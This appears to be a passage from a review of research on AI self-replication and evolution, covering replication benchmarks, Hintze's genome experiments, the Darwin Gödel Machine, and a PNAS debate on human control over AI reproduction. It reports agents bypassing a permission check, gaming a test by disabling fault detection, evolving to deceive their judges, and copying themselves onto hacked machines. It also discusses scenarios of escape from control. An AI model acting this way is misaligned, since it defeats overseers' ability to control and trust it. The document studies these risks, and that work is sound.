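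Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of exact copying in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each with about 70 billion weights, to software that let them run commands. They told each model to replicate itself on the machine where it was running. Qwen produced a separate working copy in nine of ten trials, and Llama did so in five of ten. In one failed trial, the agent shut down the program that ran its own model because of a suspected conflict.

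The setting was easy because the agent started in the folder that held all its files and the machine had room for two models. Pan and colleagues also had agents tell their copies to replicate too. Some of these chains succeeded, but a chain of exact copies contains only one genotype, however long it gets.

### How well can models copy themselves?

Copying a model to someone else's computer is harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, built a set of 20 tasks called RepliBench to measure the necessary skills, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and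 keeping it running. The institute cautions that the tasks are simplified, and it had found no evidence of models trying to replicate without being asked.

Later tests combined more of the steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models, when told to, broke into vulnerable machines on a test network and set up working copies of a model there. The commercial models, however, copied Qwen's weights instead of their own. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thought this would be much harder on a moderately well-monitored company network, partly because moving 100 gigabytes of weights attracts attention.

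*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, found that models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The experiments did not show a model spreading by itself across real household devices, as Gulf News points out in *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

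These tests mostly measure what models can do when told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) argues that a high success rate is not the same as a high risk. The study instead gave more than 20 agents ordinary operational tasks, such as keeping a service running under threat of termination, and reports that significant replication risks were common. This differs from the institute's finding, but the institute used different tasks, and starting another copy can be a reasonable way to keep a service running.

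None of this work tested whether copies vary and pass on the variation. A model wouldn't need to evolve to spread widely, since the internet worm of 1988 did so without evolving.

### A text that builds its own copier

In most of Hintze's experiments, the genome is a text, which the environment, called the box in the preprint, runs as a program. The program builds a new language model and trains it to write out that same text in response to a fixed prompt. The box then gives the model the prompt and records what it writes, one character at a time. That output is the offspring's genome, and the cycle starts again. The text therefore serves both as instructions to follow and as something to copy, a double use that the mathematician John von Neumann had proposed for self-reproducing machines.

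Mutations arise as the model writes. For each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible character, and the box picks a character at random according to those probabilities. Better training makes copying more accurate, because a model that has memorised its genome well gives the right character a probability very close to 1.

The first genome was 1,791 characters long and built a model with about 1.2 million weights. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and the mutations in the other 17 were all lethal. Nearly all of the genome was ordinary program code, which mutations easily break, a problem Ray had designed Tierra's language to avoid. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, one mutation in a comment did no harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

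Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote this genome under Hintze's direction. Hintze then asked other models to write such a genome and let them revise it after failures. Five of nine leading models wrote one whose offspring reproduced in turn, as did two of seven open models with 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the 18 compressed models that ran on local computers did. Most of the larger models had only one conversation each, so another attempt might have changed some of these results.

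The box runs the training program and draws the characters, so one could object that the box does the copying. Hintze replies that every organism depends on an environment, and that viruses use their host's machinery to reproduce. The reply works here because the box applies the same steps to every text, and whether a text comes out intact depends on the trainer it specifies. In a genetic algorithm, the strings don't affect whether they are copied intact.

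### Two mutations, and a population that died of speed

Hintze wanted to see selection improve copying, which required mutations that changed a program slightly without breaking it. Hintze gave a new ancestor 48 lines of simple arithmetic that set the size of its model and how the model trained, so damage to one line changed one of these settings slightly. Hintze deliberately made the ancestor a poor copier, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

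Each of the 100 organisms in a generation received a budget of B = 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training its model cost C, and each offspring cost a further R = 1 trillion. The number of offspring, rounded down, was

k = (B − C) / R

The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion operations, so it had 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and picked 100 at random for the next generation, without scoring them. Hintze had set the budget and how much of it each activity used, but otherwise did not impose selection.

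An ancestor had 24 offspring, of which 5.5% were exact copies, so it left about 1.3 exact copies on average, barely enough to replace itself. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms could reproduce. Two mutations then spread through the population.

| Organism | Cost of training (trillion operations) | Exact copies among its offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 2 of 24 |
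| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 12 of 21 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 21 of 25 |

Each mutation deleted a line break, which disabled two of the arithmetic lines. The first made the model slightly larger and let it train longer. This left less of the budget for producing offspring, but many more of the offspring were exact copies. The second raised the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments in each training step, and also made training use less of the budget. By generation 16, average copy fidelity was 92%. If errors occur independently, the error rate had fallen from about one in 950 characters to one in 33,000.

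In an earlier experiment, Hintze had chosen parents in proportion to how little computation their training took, with no fixed budget. In generation 17, a mutant with destroyed settings, which had barely trained its model, filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its model had not learned the genome, so its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

As in Ofria's case, the rule measured something other than what the experimenter cared about. Here it rewarded the mutant without limit for using few resources. Under the fixed budget, the same mutant could have left at most 40 offspring, all sterile, and its line would have died out without eliminating the others.

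### What happened to content that selection ignored

The genomes so far contained little besides the means of copying. Hintze next gave three lineages other content. Each lineage had only one organism at a time, and one of its offspring always replaced it. This allowed Hintze to run the lineages for hundreds of steps, but not to observe the effects of competition in a population.

One lineage had to evolve a controller for a simple game. Blocks fall towards an agent, which has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. Because the agent has a blind spot, it must remember what it saw a moment earlier. The controller was a string of 64 letters in the genome, each specifying what to do in one situation. The ancestor's random controller handled 47.5% of the 80 trials correctly. At each step, the box scored the controllers of 20 offspring and kept the highest-scoring offspring that could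 reproduce. The lineage had a perfect controller at step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

The lineage found the solution largely because Hintze had decided where mutations would fall. A model that memorises its genome well would hardly ever vary the controller, so this lineage's training program scrambled some of the controller's letters in the training data. Offspring then differed from their parent in about 4 of the controller's 64 letters, while the rest of the genome was usually copied intact. The search was about as fast when an ordinary program mutated the letters and no language model was involved. The language model had passed on the controller without slowing its evolution, but it hadn't helped to find the solution.

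Another lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers, and its models learned to answer the questions. Selection favoured only copying that was accurate and used few resources. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the number of questions the lineage answered correctly had fallen from 100 to 84. Wrong answers did not reduce an organism's number of offspring, so selection did not remove the errors.

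The third lineage carried a short story and evolved under the same selection. The story lost its title and about 40% of its length. The number of operations needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. Along the way, the model lost its attention layer, the part that relates different places in a text to one another. It could still copy because a table of which character belongs at which position was enough, but by then it was barely a language model.

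Parts of the copying machinery also decayed when selection did not act on them. In the lineage selected only for its controller, a mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy. At step 97, the code that scrambled the controller lost the ability to write three of the twelve possible letters.

### Mutating the weights directly

Retraining a model in every generation takes a lot of computation. In Hintze's next experiment, offspring inherited their parent's weights instead. Each model generated text that contained a controller for the block game and a program for copying the model's weights with small random changes. A mutation in the weights could therefore change the controller, the copying program or both.

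The ancestor had 10,761 weights and handled half of the trials correctly. Each additional trial an organism handled correctly raised its fitness by 20%, as long as its copying program still worked. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

| Chance of changing each weight | Weights changed per copy, on average | Average accuracy at the end | Best population |
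|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 57% | 65% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 59% | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57% | 68% |

At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, and at the next highest, 12 did. Harmful mutations built up faster than selection removed them. At the lower rates, most populations survived, but a growing share of their organisms couldn't reproduce. About 70% of the text was copying code, so most mutations that changed the text were in that code, and few improved the controller.

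Another 12 populations at the highest rate stopped mutating. In each, a mutation in the weights had altered the copying program so that the computer treated the instruction for changing the weights as a comment. The program still copied the weights, now without errors. Selection favoured low mutation rates here, as it had in Avida, but a change of two characters in the program's text reduced the mutation rate to zero, and these populations could no longer improve.

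Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies no fitness. All 80 populations under this rule died out, some because too few offspring differed from their parents. A better design might still work, such as one that aims mutations at the controller, as the text genome did.

### Teaching a new model from scratch

All of these models were tiny, and their text genomes contained almost everything they had learned. A useful language model has learned far more than it could write out in one text. Unless it copies its weights, it can pass this on only by producing examples for a new model to learn from.

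Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights and is one of the smallest models that can handle general language. It was too small to write a working genome on its own, so Hintze first trained it to produce one. One program in the genome collected text from the parent. Another trained a child, which started with random weights, to match the parent's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word). The child also practised writing out the genome.

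After 2 billion tokens of training, 11 of 16 offspring texts were exact copies of the genome, and two more still produced the right programs. Offspring counted as viable if their texts produced the right programs, because training a model from every text would have cost too much.

The child recovered much less of the parent's other abilities. Hintze found that, across seven standard tests, the child recovered an average of 36% of the parent's margin over guessing. For example, on a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, a child that scores 35% when its parent scores 55% has recovered a third of the margin. The child did better on material close to what the parent tends to write unprompted, and on facts the parent answered with the most confidence.

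| Measure | Parent | Child after 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered correctly, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Easy programming attempts that passed | 81% | 39% |
| Medium programming attempts that passed | 64% | 14% |
| Hard programming attempts that passed | 34% | 0% |

More training should help, but it's unclear how much. A fitted curve levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line, which would keep rising, fits the data just as well. Hintze estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would have about two-thirds of its parent's knowledge. This seems to refer to the facts, for which a fitted curve predicts 57 correct answers, compared with the parent's 79.

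Errors would probably add up over generations. If each child recovered 36% of its parent's margin, a great-grandchild would keep less than 5% of the original's. Nobody has measured this, because the one grandchild in the experiment trained on only 100 million tokens and had no viable offspring. It probably needed more training, since a child trained on the same amount had no viable offspring either. But teaching has not yet produced a lineage that keeps going.

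Training one child on 2 billion tokens took about two days on an H200, a data-centre processor that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. Training a child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training 100 of them on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. Hintze concludes that evolving a population of good copies is currently infeasible. That is true for a hobbyist, but a large company could easily afford the $10,000 to $20,000 needed to train 100 children on 2 billion tokens each. For a company, the loss of ability is the bigger obstacle.

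### The gap between the models that evolved and the models people use

The models that evolved had between about 10,000 and a million weights, and most of them could only write out their own genomes. The smallest model that wrote a working genome when asked had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. If the compute needed for teaching rises in proportion to size, teaching one child of such a model would take about 90 days on hardware as fast as an H200, even with only 2 billion tokens. A larger child would probably also need more text.

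Another limit is the small number of runs with text genomes. Hintze ran hundreds of populations with weights as the genome, but reports only one text-genome population that improved its copying under the fixed budget, and one lineage for each kind of content. One clear example is enough to show that text genomes can evolve, but it would take many more runs to establish how often a population gets through a bottleneck of about ten fertile organisms, or how fast facts decay when they are not under selection.

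Hintze also warns that someone could already evolve small replicators to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks, but didn't test this. The block game gave partial credit over 80 trials, so small improvements in a controller raised its score. With many security weaknesses, an attack may earn no credit until it works. In Avida, no population evolved EQU when the simpler functions earned nothing.

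A model could copy its weights exactly and then train the copy a little further on a collection of texts that the model inherits, alters and passes on. The copy would start with all its parent's abilities, so it would need much less teaching, and changes to the texts could still produce variation. Hintze calls this method Lamarckian, after the biologist who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Hintze did not test it and knows of no one who has combined all of these steps.

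## What changes when an AI agent chooses the changes in its successor?

Mutations in Tierra and Avida flip a bit or change an instruction regardless of whether this helps the organism, and selection then preserves the few changes that do. An AI agent that rewrites its own code or trains a successor can instead choose a change because it expects an improvement. The agent may be wrong, so researchers who build such systems usually test each new version before they let it produce successors.

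Inheritance can also be Lamarckian, meaning that a successor starts with notes, tools or skills its parent acquired. This can pass on bad habits as easily as good ones. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) give the hypothetical example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check to finish a task. The problem ends with that task if the agent keeps no record of the workaround. But if it saves the workaround as a reusable skill and earns a high score, later versions may inherit the skill and use it in situations where nobody would have allowed it.

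### How fast an improvement spreads

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare Darwinian, Lamarckian and what they call agent-directed evolution in one simple model. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and only individuals whose action suits that state reproduce. A lineage's behaviour is f, the share of its members that take the action suited to the first state. If the first state occurs with probability p, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when f = p. If all its members took the same action, the lineage would die out the first time the other state occurred.

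In Lo and Zhao's numerical example, p jumps from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and all the others still have f = 0.4. They count the generations until the population has recovered 99% of the growth it lost because of the jump. That loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the population's average behaviour and p, so the gap has to shrink to about a tenth of its initial size.

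Under Darwinian evolution, individuals don't change their behaviour, so the adapted lineage has to outgrow the rest. It grows by about 8% per generation relative to the others. To go from 1 in 10,000 to 90% of the population, it must grow about 90,000-fold relative to them, which takes about 141 generations. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap to the adapted behaviour, and their offspring inherit the result. Closing 90% of the gap takes 22 generations, since 0.9^22 is just under 0.1. Under agent-directed evolution, each generation also tries out a variant of its behaviour before it learns. The variant closes a random share of the gap, between nothing and half. On average, 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 of the gap remains after each generation, so closing 90% of it takes six generations.

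These estimates agree well with Lo and Zhao's simulations.

| Kind of evolution | Generations, estimated as above | Generations, simulated average |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 141 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, best of ten variants | 4 | 3.9 |

Much of this advantage comes from the model's assumptions. In the model, learning and search always move behaviour in the right direction, by an uncertain distance. The model also has no mutation, so the Darwinian figure measures how long selection takes to spread a behaviour that already exists. Without that one adapted individual in 10,000, the Darwinian population would never adapt. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how long blind mutation would take to find an improvement, which was the slow part in many Avida runs.

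Lo and Zhao prove that the three kinds rank in this order in the long run if learning is effective enough, which in the example means closing more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. Slower learning can still win over a shorter period when the adapted lineage starts out rare. At 5% per generation, learning alone would shrink the gap to a tenth of its original size in 45 generations, long before selection could.

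More search has diminishing returns. Generating ten variants per generation instead of one saves little more than two generations, because no variant can close more than half the gap. If each variant uses resources, an agent trying to limit its total use should generate fewer of them on hard problems, where even the best variant makes little progress.

### A theory without guaranteed improvement

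Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, drops the assumption that successors tend to be better. In this model, people and programs control different things. People set the fitness f of each program, which is the amount of computing power they allocate to its descendants. The program determines which successors it designs. If Q(n, m) is the probability that program m designs program n, and y(m) is the amount of program m in one generation, then the amount of program n in the next is

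y′(n) = sum over all m of Q(n, m) × f(m) × y(m)

Harris assumes that the possible programs form an endless tree, in which each program has one parent and no line of descent returns to an earlier design. Biological mutations, by contrast, are small and roughly reversible. Harris also assumes that programs don't communicate, combine code from different lineages, or adjust their designs in response to other programs or to people.

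One classical result that fails here is Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930. From one generation to the next,

change in mean fitness = (variance of fitness / mean fitness) + average change from parent to offspring

If offspring are exact copies, the last term is zero, and mean fitness can't fall because variance is never negative. Suppose half of a population has fitness 1 and the other half has fitness 3. The mean is 2, the variance is 1, and exact copying raises the mean to 2.5. But if every program designs successors half as fit as itself, the mean falls to 1.25, even though selection still favours the better programs. The last term is small in biology when mutations are rare, but a redesign can change everything about a program at once. The model allows a line of programs in which each designs a slightly worse successor, until fitness reaches zero.

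Eigen's theory of mutation and selection, the source of the error threshold, also no longer applies in its usual form. It covers a limited number of genotypes that mutate into one another, and a population of these normally settles into a stable mixture. On Harris's tree, every generation consists of new designs, so the population can't settle in this way, and its mean fitness can rise and fall forever.

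The lineage exponent determines long-run success in the model. It is the average factor by which a program's line of descendants multiplies per generation. Suppose program A has fitness 4, but all its descendants have fitness 1.5. Program B has fitness 1, and all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's lineage is four times as large as B's, so an evaluator who looked only at that generation would choose A. After six generations, B's lineage is larger, at 32 to about 30, and A's share then shrinks towards zero.

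Harris proves that mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance η of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever makes more locked copies. This keeps a good design from disappearing when its other successors turn out worse. If fitness has no upper limit, useless programs can remain a large part of the population.

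Under the same conditions, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. Some of the offspring of a program that keeps redesigning itself are locked copies or worse designs, so near the maximum it grows more slowly than programs that only copy themselves. Selection also favoured lineages that stopped changing in Avida and in some of Hintze's populations. Harris's version is less damaging because it ends near the best reachable design, while those populations stopped far short of theirs.

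Harris also considers what happens if people judge the programs and some programs gain fitness by deceiving the judges. If capability and deception each add to fitness, and a program's skill at one has no effect on how the other develops in its successors, both rise to their maximum. This result depends heavily on the assumption that their contributions add up. If deception took effort away from useful work, the fittest reachable program might deceive very little. Harris suggests removing the reward for deceiving people by basing reproduction on objective measures of performance, but acknowledges that programs could still exploit those measures. Ofria's test in Avida was completely automatic, and organisms still evolved that performed differently in it than outside it.

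All these results are theorems about an unlimited number of generations, and none uses data from real AI systems. They show which arguments about self-designing programs need extra assumptions, but don't predict what any particular system will do within a hundred generations.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system of coding agents that edit their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each new version on programming tasks instead.

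An agent consists of Python code that controls how a language model works, including its instructions, its tools and the order of its steps. A new agent inherits a copy of this code with its parent's edits. The language model stays the same, so only the software around it evolves.

The experiment starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. The system then repeats the following steps 80 times, adding agents to an archive as it goes:

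1. It picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance is roughly proportional to its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

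The researchers imposed most of this selection by choosing the tests and writing the rule for picking parents, which the agents could not edit. The last step is closer to selection in Tierra, where a program that can't reproduce leaves no descendants, no matter how well it does anything else.

On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided selection during evolution. On the full set, the best agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Such a drop is expected when a system picks the highest of many scores that are partly luck.

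The remaining gain looks real, because it carried over to other conditions.

| Test of the evolved code | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, run with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

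The agents made changes that a human programmer might have made. The first agent had to handle whole files, but later agents gained tools for viewing a few lines of a file and replacing a piece of text. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt.

Two comparisons help explain the gains. When the first agent made all the edits, scores rose early and then tapered off, which suggests that the evolved agents had become better at editing as well as at the tasks. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, it made very little progress. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, so a system that always discarded the lower scorer would have lost that line.

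The archive also shows that choosing changes for their expected effect doesn't remove the need for selection. The parents had read their own test logs and expected every edit to help, but some edits made the agents worse or left them unable to edit code. Lo and Zhao also describe an agent that earned a perfect score by disabling the means of detecting a fault it was supposed to fix.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead picks parents by judging each agent on all the agents descended from it. This comes close to using Harris's lineage exponent as a practical score. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents and Gödel Agent also let agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications.

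### A language model writes programs for Core War

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents worked on ordinary software, which makes them hard to compare with Tierra's organisms. Core War is a closer comparison, because its programs, called warriors, share one memory and try to make each other crash. Ray had thought Core War's language, Redcode, was too brittle to evolve.

In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write the mutations. They gave it a short manual for Redcode and an existing warrior, and asked it to change the warrior in ways that might improve its performance. It received no battle results, so its changes were guesses. The approach goes back to *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), which replaced random mutation of code with edits by a language model.

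Simulated battles then determined which variants survived. Within each round, the system grouped warriors into many types by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and kept the best warrior of each type.

On average, a warrior that the language model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% of 294 warriors written by people. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a separate warrior against each of the 294, with 1,000 mutation steps per run. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior won or drew. But the average evolved warrior won or drew against only 27.9% of them, because it had adapted to the one opponent it evolved against.

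To get more general warriors, Kumar and colleagues ran the process in rounds, each evolving a new warrior against the winners of earlier rounds. They repeated this from 96 different starting warriors. On average, later winners did better against human-written warriors that they had not been evolved against. One of the best beat 80% of them. The winners also came to behave more alike across runs, although their code remained as varied as before. Using the same language model in every run might explain the similar behavior, but one would then expect the code to become more alike too.

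These results show that a language model can supply useful variation in a brittle language, but they don't show how much better it is than random mutation. Kumar and colleagues argue that random mutation would be far slower because most changes break the program, but their main experiments don't test this. Ray's judgement of Redcode was too strong, because earlier researchers had evolved warriors with random changes. One group produced some of the best warriors for a very small memory, though most of these methods did not scale to the full game. These warriors had an easier task than Tierra's organisms because the experimenters' software copied them.

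A language model may also keep proposing similar changes, a weakness that random mutation lacks. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) compares the two directly by applying long chains of mutations to small programs, some by a language model and some at random. When the model produced an invalid program, the system sent it back with the reason for the failure, for up to five retries, and no chain ended for lack of a valid program.

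### Which findings depend on blind mutation?

The brittleness that led Ray to redesign machine code matters much less when an agent chooses the changes. An agent can update every part of a program that depends on an edit, then run the result and repair it before it counts as a successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved ordinary Python this way. Such agents still produce broken successors, but at a rate low enough for evolution to continue.

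The error threshold takes a different form when an agent designs its successors. With blind copying errors, a type persists only if σQ > 1, where σ is its relative speed and Q is its copy fidelity. Harris proves a similar bound for designed successors. If at least a share η of every program's successors are as fit as the program itself, the lineage of a program with fitness f multiplies by at least ηf per generation in the long run. Here η takes the place of Q. Q falls steeply with program length. At one error per 1,000 instructions, only about one in 22,000 copies of a 10,000-instruction program would be exact. But an agent that edits 50 lines of such a program can copy the rest perfectly, so η depends mainly on how good its edits are.

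A lineage can therefore still collapse if its agents design poor successors, however accurately computers copy files. If only one redesign in four is as good as its parent, a lineage needs more than four times its rivals' fitness for the bound to guarantee that it will outgrow them. An archive largely removes this danger because the system can go back to an earlier version.

Directed variation also speeds up the search for complex functions, but it doesn't remove the obstacles. In Avida, some populations reached EQU only after a harmful mutation that a second mutation turned into an advantage, and such pairs were rare. An agent that understands how the two changes fit together can make both in one edit. Otherwise it has to get through the harmful step first, as a blind search does. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed its archive to get past versions that were temporarily worse.

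Selection for the measured quantity does not depend on blind mutation. A language model wrote every change to the Core War specialists, yet they beat the opponents that had determined their scores and lost to most others. An agent that chooses the changes can make the problem worse, because its own search also aims at the measure, whereas mutations in Ofria's experiment were equally likely to arise whether or not they helped an organism pass the test.

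Lo and Zhao extend their model to an evaluator with the wrong target. Search and learning then move behaviour to that target just as fast as they would have moved it to the right one, and extra variants speed this up. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.6 but the evaluator rewards 0.7. With one variant per generation, most of the population gets close to 0.7 within about ten generations. Natural selection can still correct the mistake, because lineages at 0.6 reproduce faster, but their advantage is only about 2% per generation. If one individual in 10,000 has the right behaviour, its descendants need about 400 generations to reach half the population. Even this slow correction requires reproduction to depend on real outcomes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the test scores that guided the agents' edits also determined their chances of becoming parents, so no separate process favoured agents that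 were better than their scores indicated.

Exploitation of other programs doesn't depend on blind mutation either. Tierra's parasites and hyperparasites needed access to other organisms' code or registers, regardless of how their own code arose. The parasite 45aaa arose by chance from a single bit flip, but an agent that could read its neighbours' code might look for ways to exploit it.

There is little direct evidence on whether agents would live off one another. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did their tasks separately, so they had no more opportunity to do so than Avida's organisms have by default. Kumar and colleagues' warriors shared a memory and attacked each other, but the scoring rewarded them for outliving their opponents. A closer counterpart to Tierra would let self-modifying agents share tools, stored skills and a limited computing budget, without rewarding them for taking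 from each other.

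## Who decides which AI agents are copied, and why does it matter?

Evolution depends not only on differences between agents but also on which agents get copied. For now, people mostly decide this by choosing which models to release, which prompts to reuse and which agents to shut down. In 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher debated a philosopher in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about how long this will last and how much safety it provides.

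In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will come to meet the conditions for natural selection, and that competition between AI companies already puts these systems under selective pressure. According to Boudry and Friederich's summary in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he expects evolution to give them the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources typical of evolved creatures. Boudry and Friederich replied that this need not happen while people do the selecting, but agreed that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

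Writers disagree about whether copying done by people can count as evolution. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) holds that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without human help. bturtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, argues the opposite, pointing out that parasites also rely on hosts built by other genomes. The definition of natural selection favours bturtel, because it requires only that copies get made, no matter who makes them. But people who do the copying can also refuse, which makes a large difference to safety.

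### The argument from breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), distinguish two settings. In a breeder setting, people set the criteria and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment, and whatever spreads best becomes common. This is close to the difference between imposed and unimposed selection, but it adds the question of who can prevent a copy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

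1. Anything evolves if it gets copied with variations and some variants spread more than others. Genes and cells aren't necessary.
2. AI developers already use parts of this process to improve prompts, models and learning rules. Agents that write and deploy software may soon supply the rest.
3. In an ecosystem setting, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple programs. Tierra and Avida are part of the evidence.
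4. A breeder setting may not stay under control. Farmers selected for traits like milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help them do so.
5. Imperfect control favours the variants that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.
6. AI systems and people share some resources, so an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.

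An AI system wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people to do harm. The rabies virus is far simpler than the mammals whose behaviour it changes. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, recommends that people keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction.

According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper also includes three caveats: known agents can't fully replicate themselves, open-ended self-improvement still takes place in sandboxes, and breeder settings are less likely to end in catastrophe.

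Few critics dispute the first two steps. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), an outside assessment of the paper, holds that AI systems already meet the minimal conditions for evolution, because models vary and people reuse some more than others. Most of the disagreement is about what selection will favour and who will control it.

### How far do Tierra and Avida support it?

Tierra is a good example of an ecosystem setting. Ray never rewarded parasitism, yet parasites appeared after only about 10 to 17 rounds of reproduction. These parasites needed access to other programs' code, and Avida's organisms have that access only if researchers add it. So the Avida experiments on coevolution are good evidence of how parasites affect their hosts, but not evidence that parasites reliably arise.

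"Reliably" also seems too strong given the other results. Hyperparasites evolved in only some Tierra runs, and thieves stayed a minority in most experiments in *Tapes Together Strong*. Selfish replication can produce exploitation very quickly, but the amount depends on what programs can access and what they gain by taking it.

Ofria tried to hold replication rates constant in a breeder setting, and the attempt still went wrong twice. This supports the worry about breeder settings, but not the argument that intelligence erodes control, because his organisms had no intelligence. Ofria could change his test and try again, which shows an advantage of keeping control over reproduction.

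adaptivesoftware, in *The artificial life lesson*, rightly separates Tierra's parasites, which arose without any set goal, from programs that found ways to score well on a flawed test. Human control over copying can keep parasites from spreading, but it doesn't prevent people from rewarding the wrong trait.

### Boudry's answer

Maarten Boudry's letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral* (July 2026), condenses an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Boudry accepts the distinction between breeders and ecosystems, and agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. But he objects that current AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, so the danger is further off than the paper claims.

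On this view, an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* notes that house cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, because most of them roam unsupervised. Müller and his co-authors described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem setting, but Boudry rightly replies that its designers chose the benchmarks that largely determined which agents had offspring.

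Models whose weights anyone can download are a harder case, because they are easy to copy and modify and no central authority decides which versions spread. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, even with many breeders. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties and dog breeds without a central plan, and the lineages diverged because people wanted different things. He adds that if criminals select a model for offensive uses, the harm comes from their intentions rather than from blind evolution.

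Decentralised selection therefore need not be blind. That doesn't mean anyone could stop it, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Breeders with different aims can also favour the same trait if it serves all those aims. One example is low running cost, which matters in the market experiment described below.

Boudry also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a coding agent's skills, unlike chess skill, can be used to copy software. Air and colleagues tested models that used such skills to set up copies on other machines, but only because the researchers had told them to. This fits Boudry's view that ability alone doesn't supply a motive. A program can spread without a motive, though, as the parasite 45aaa did.

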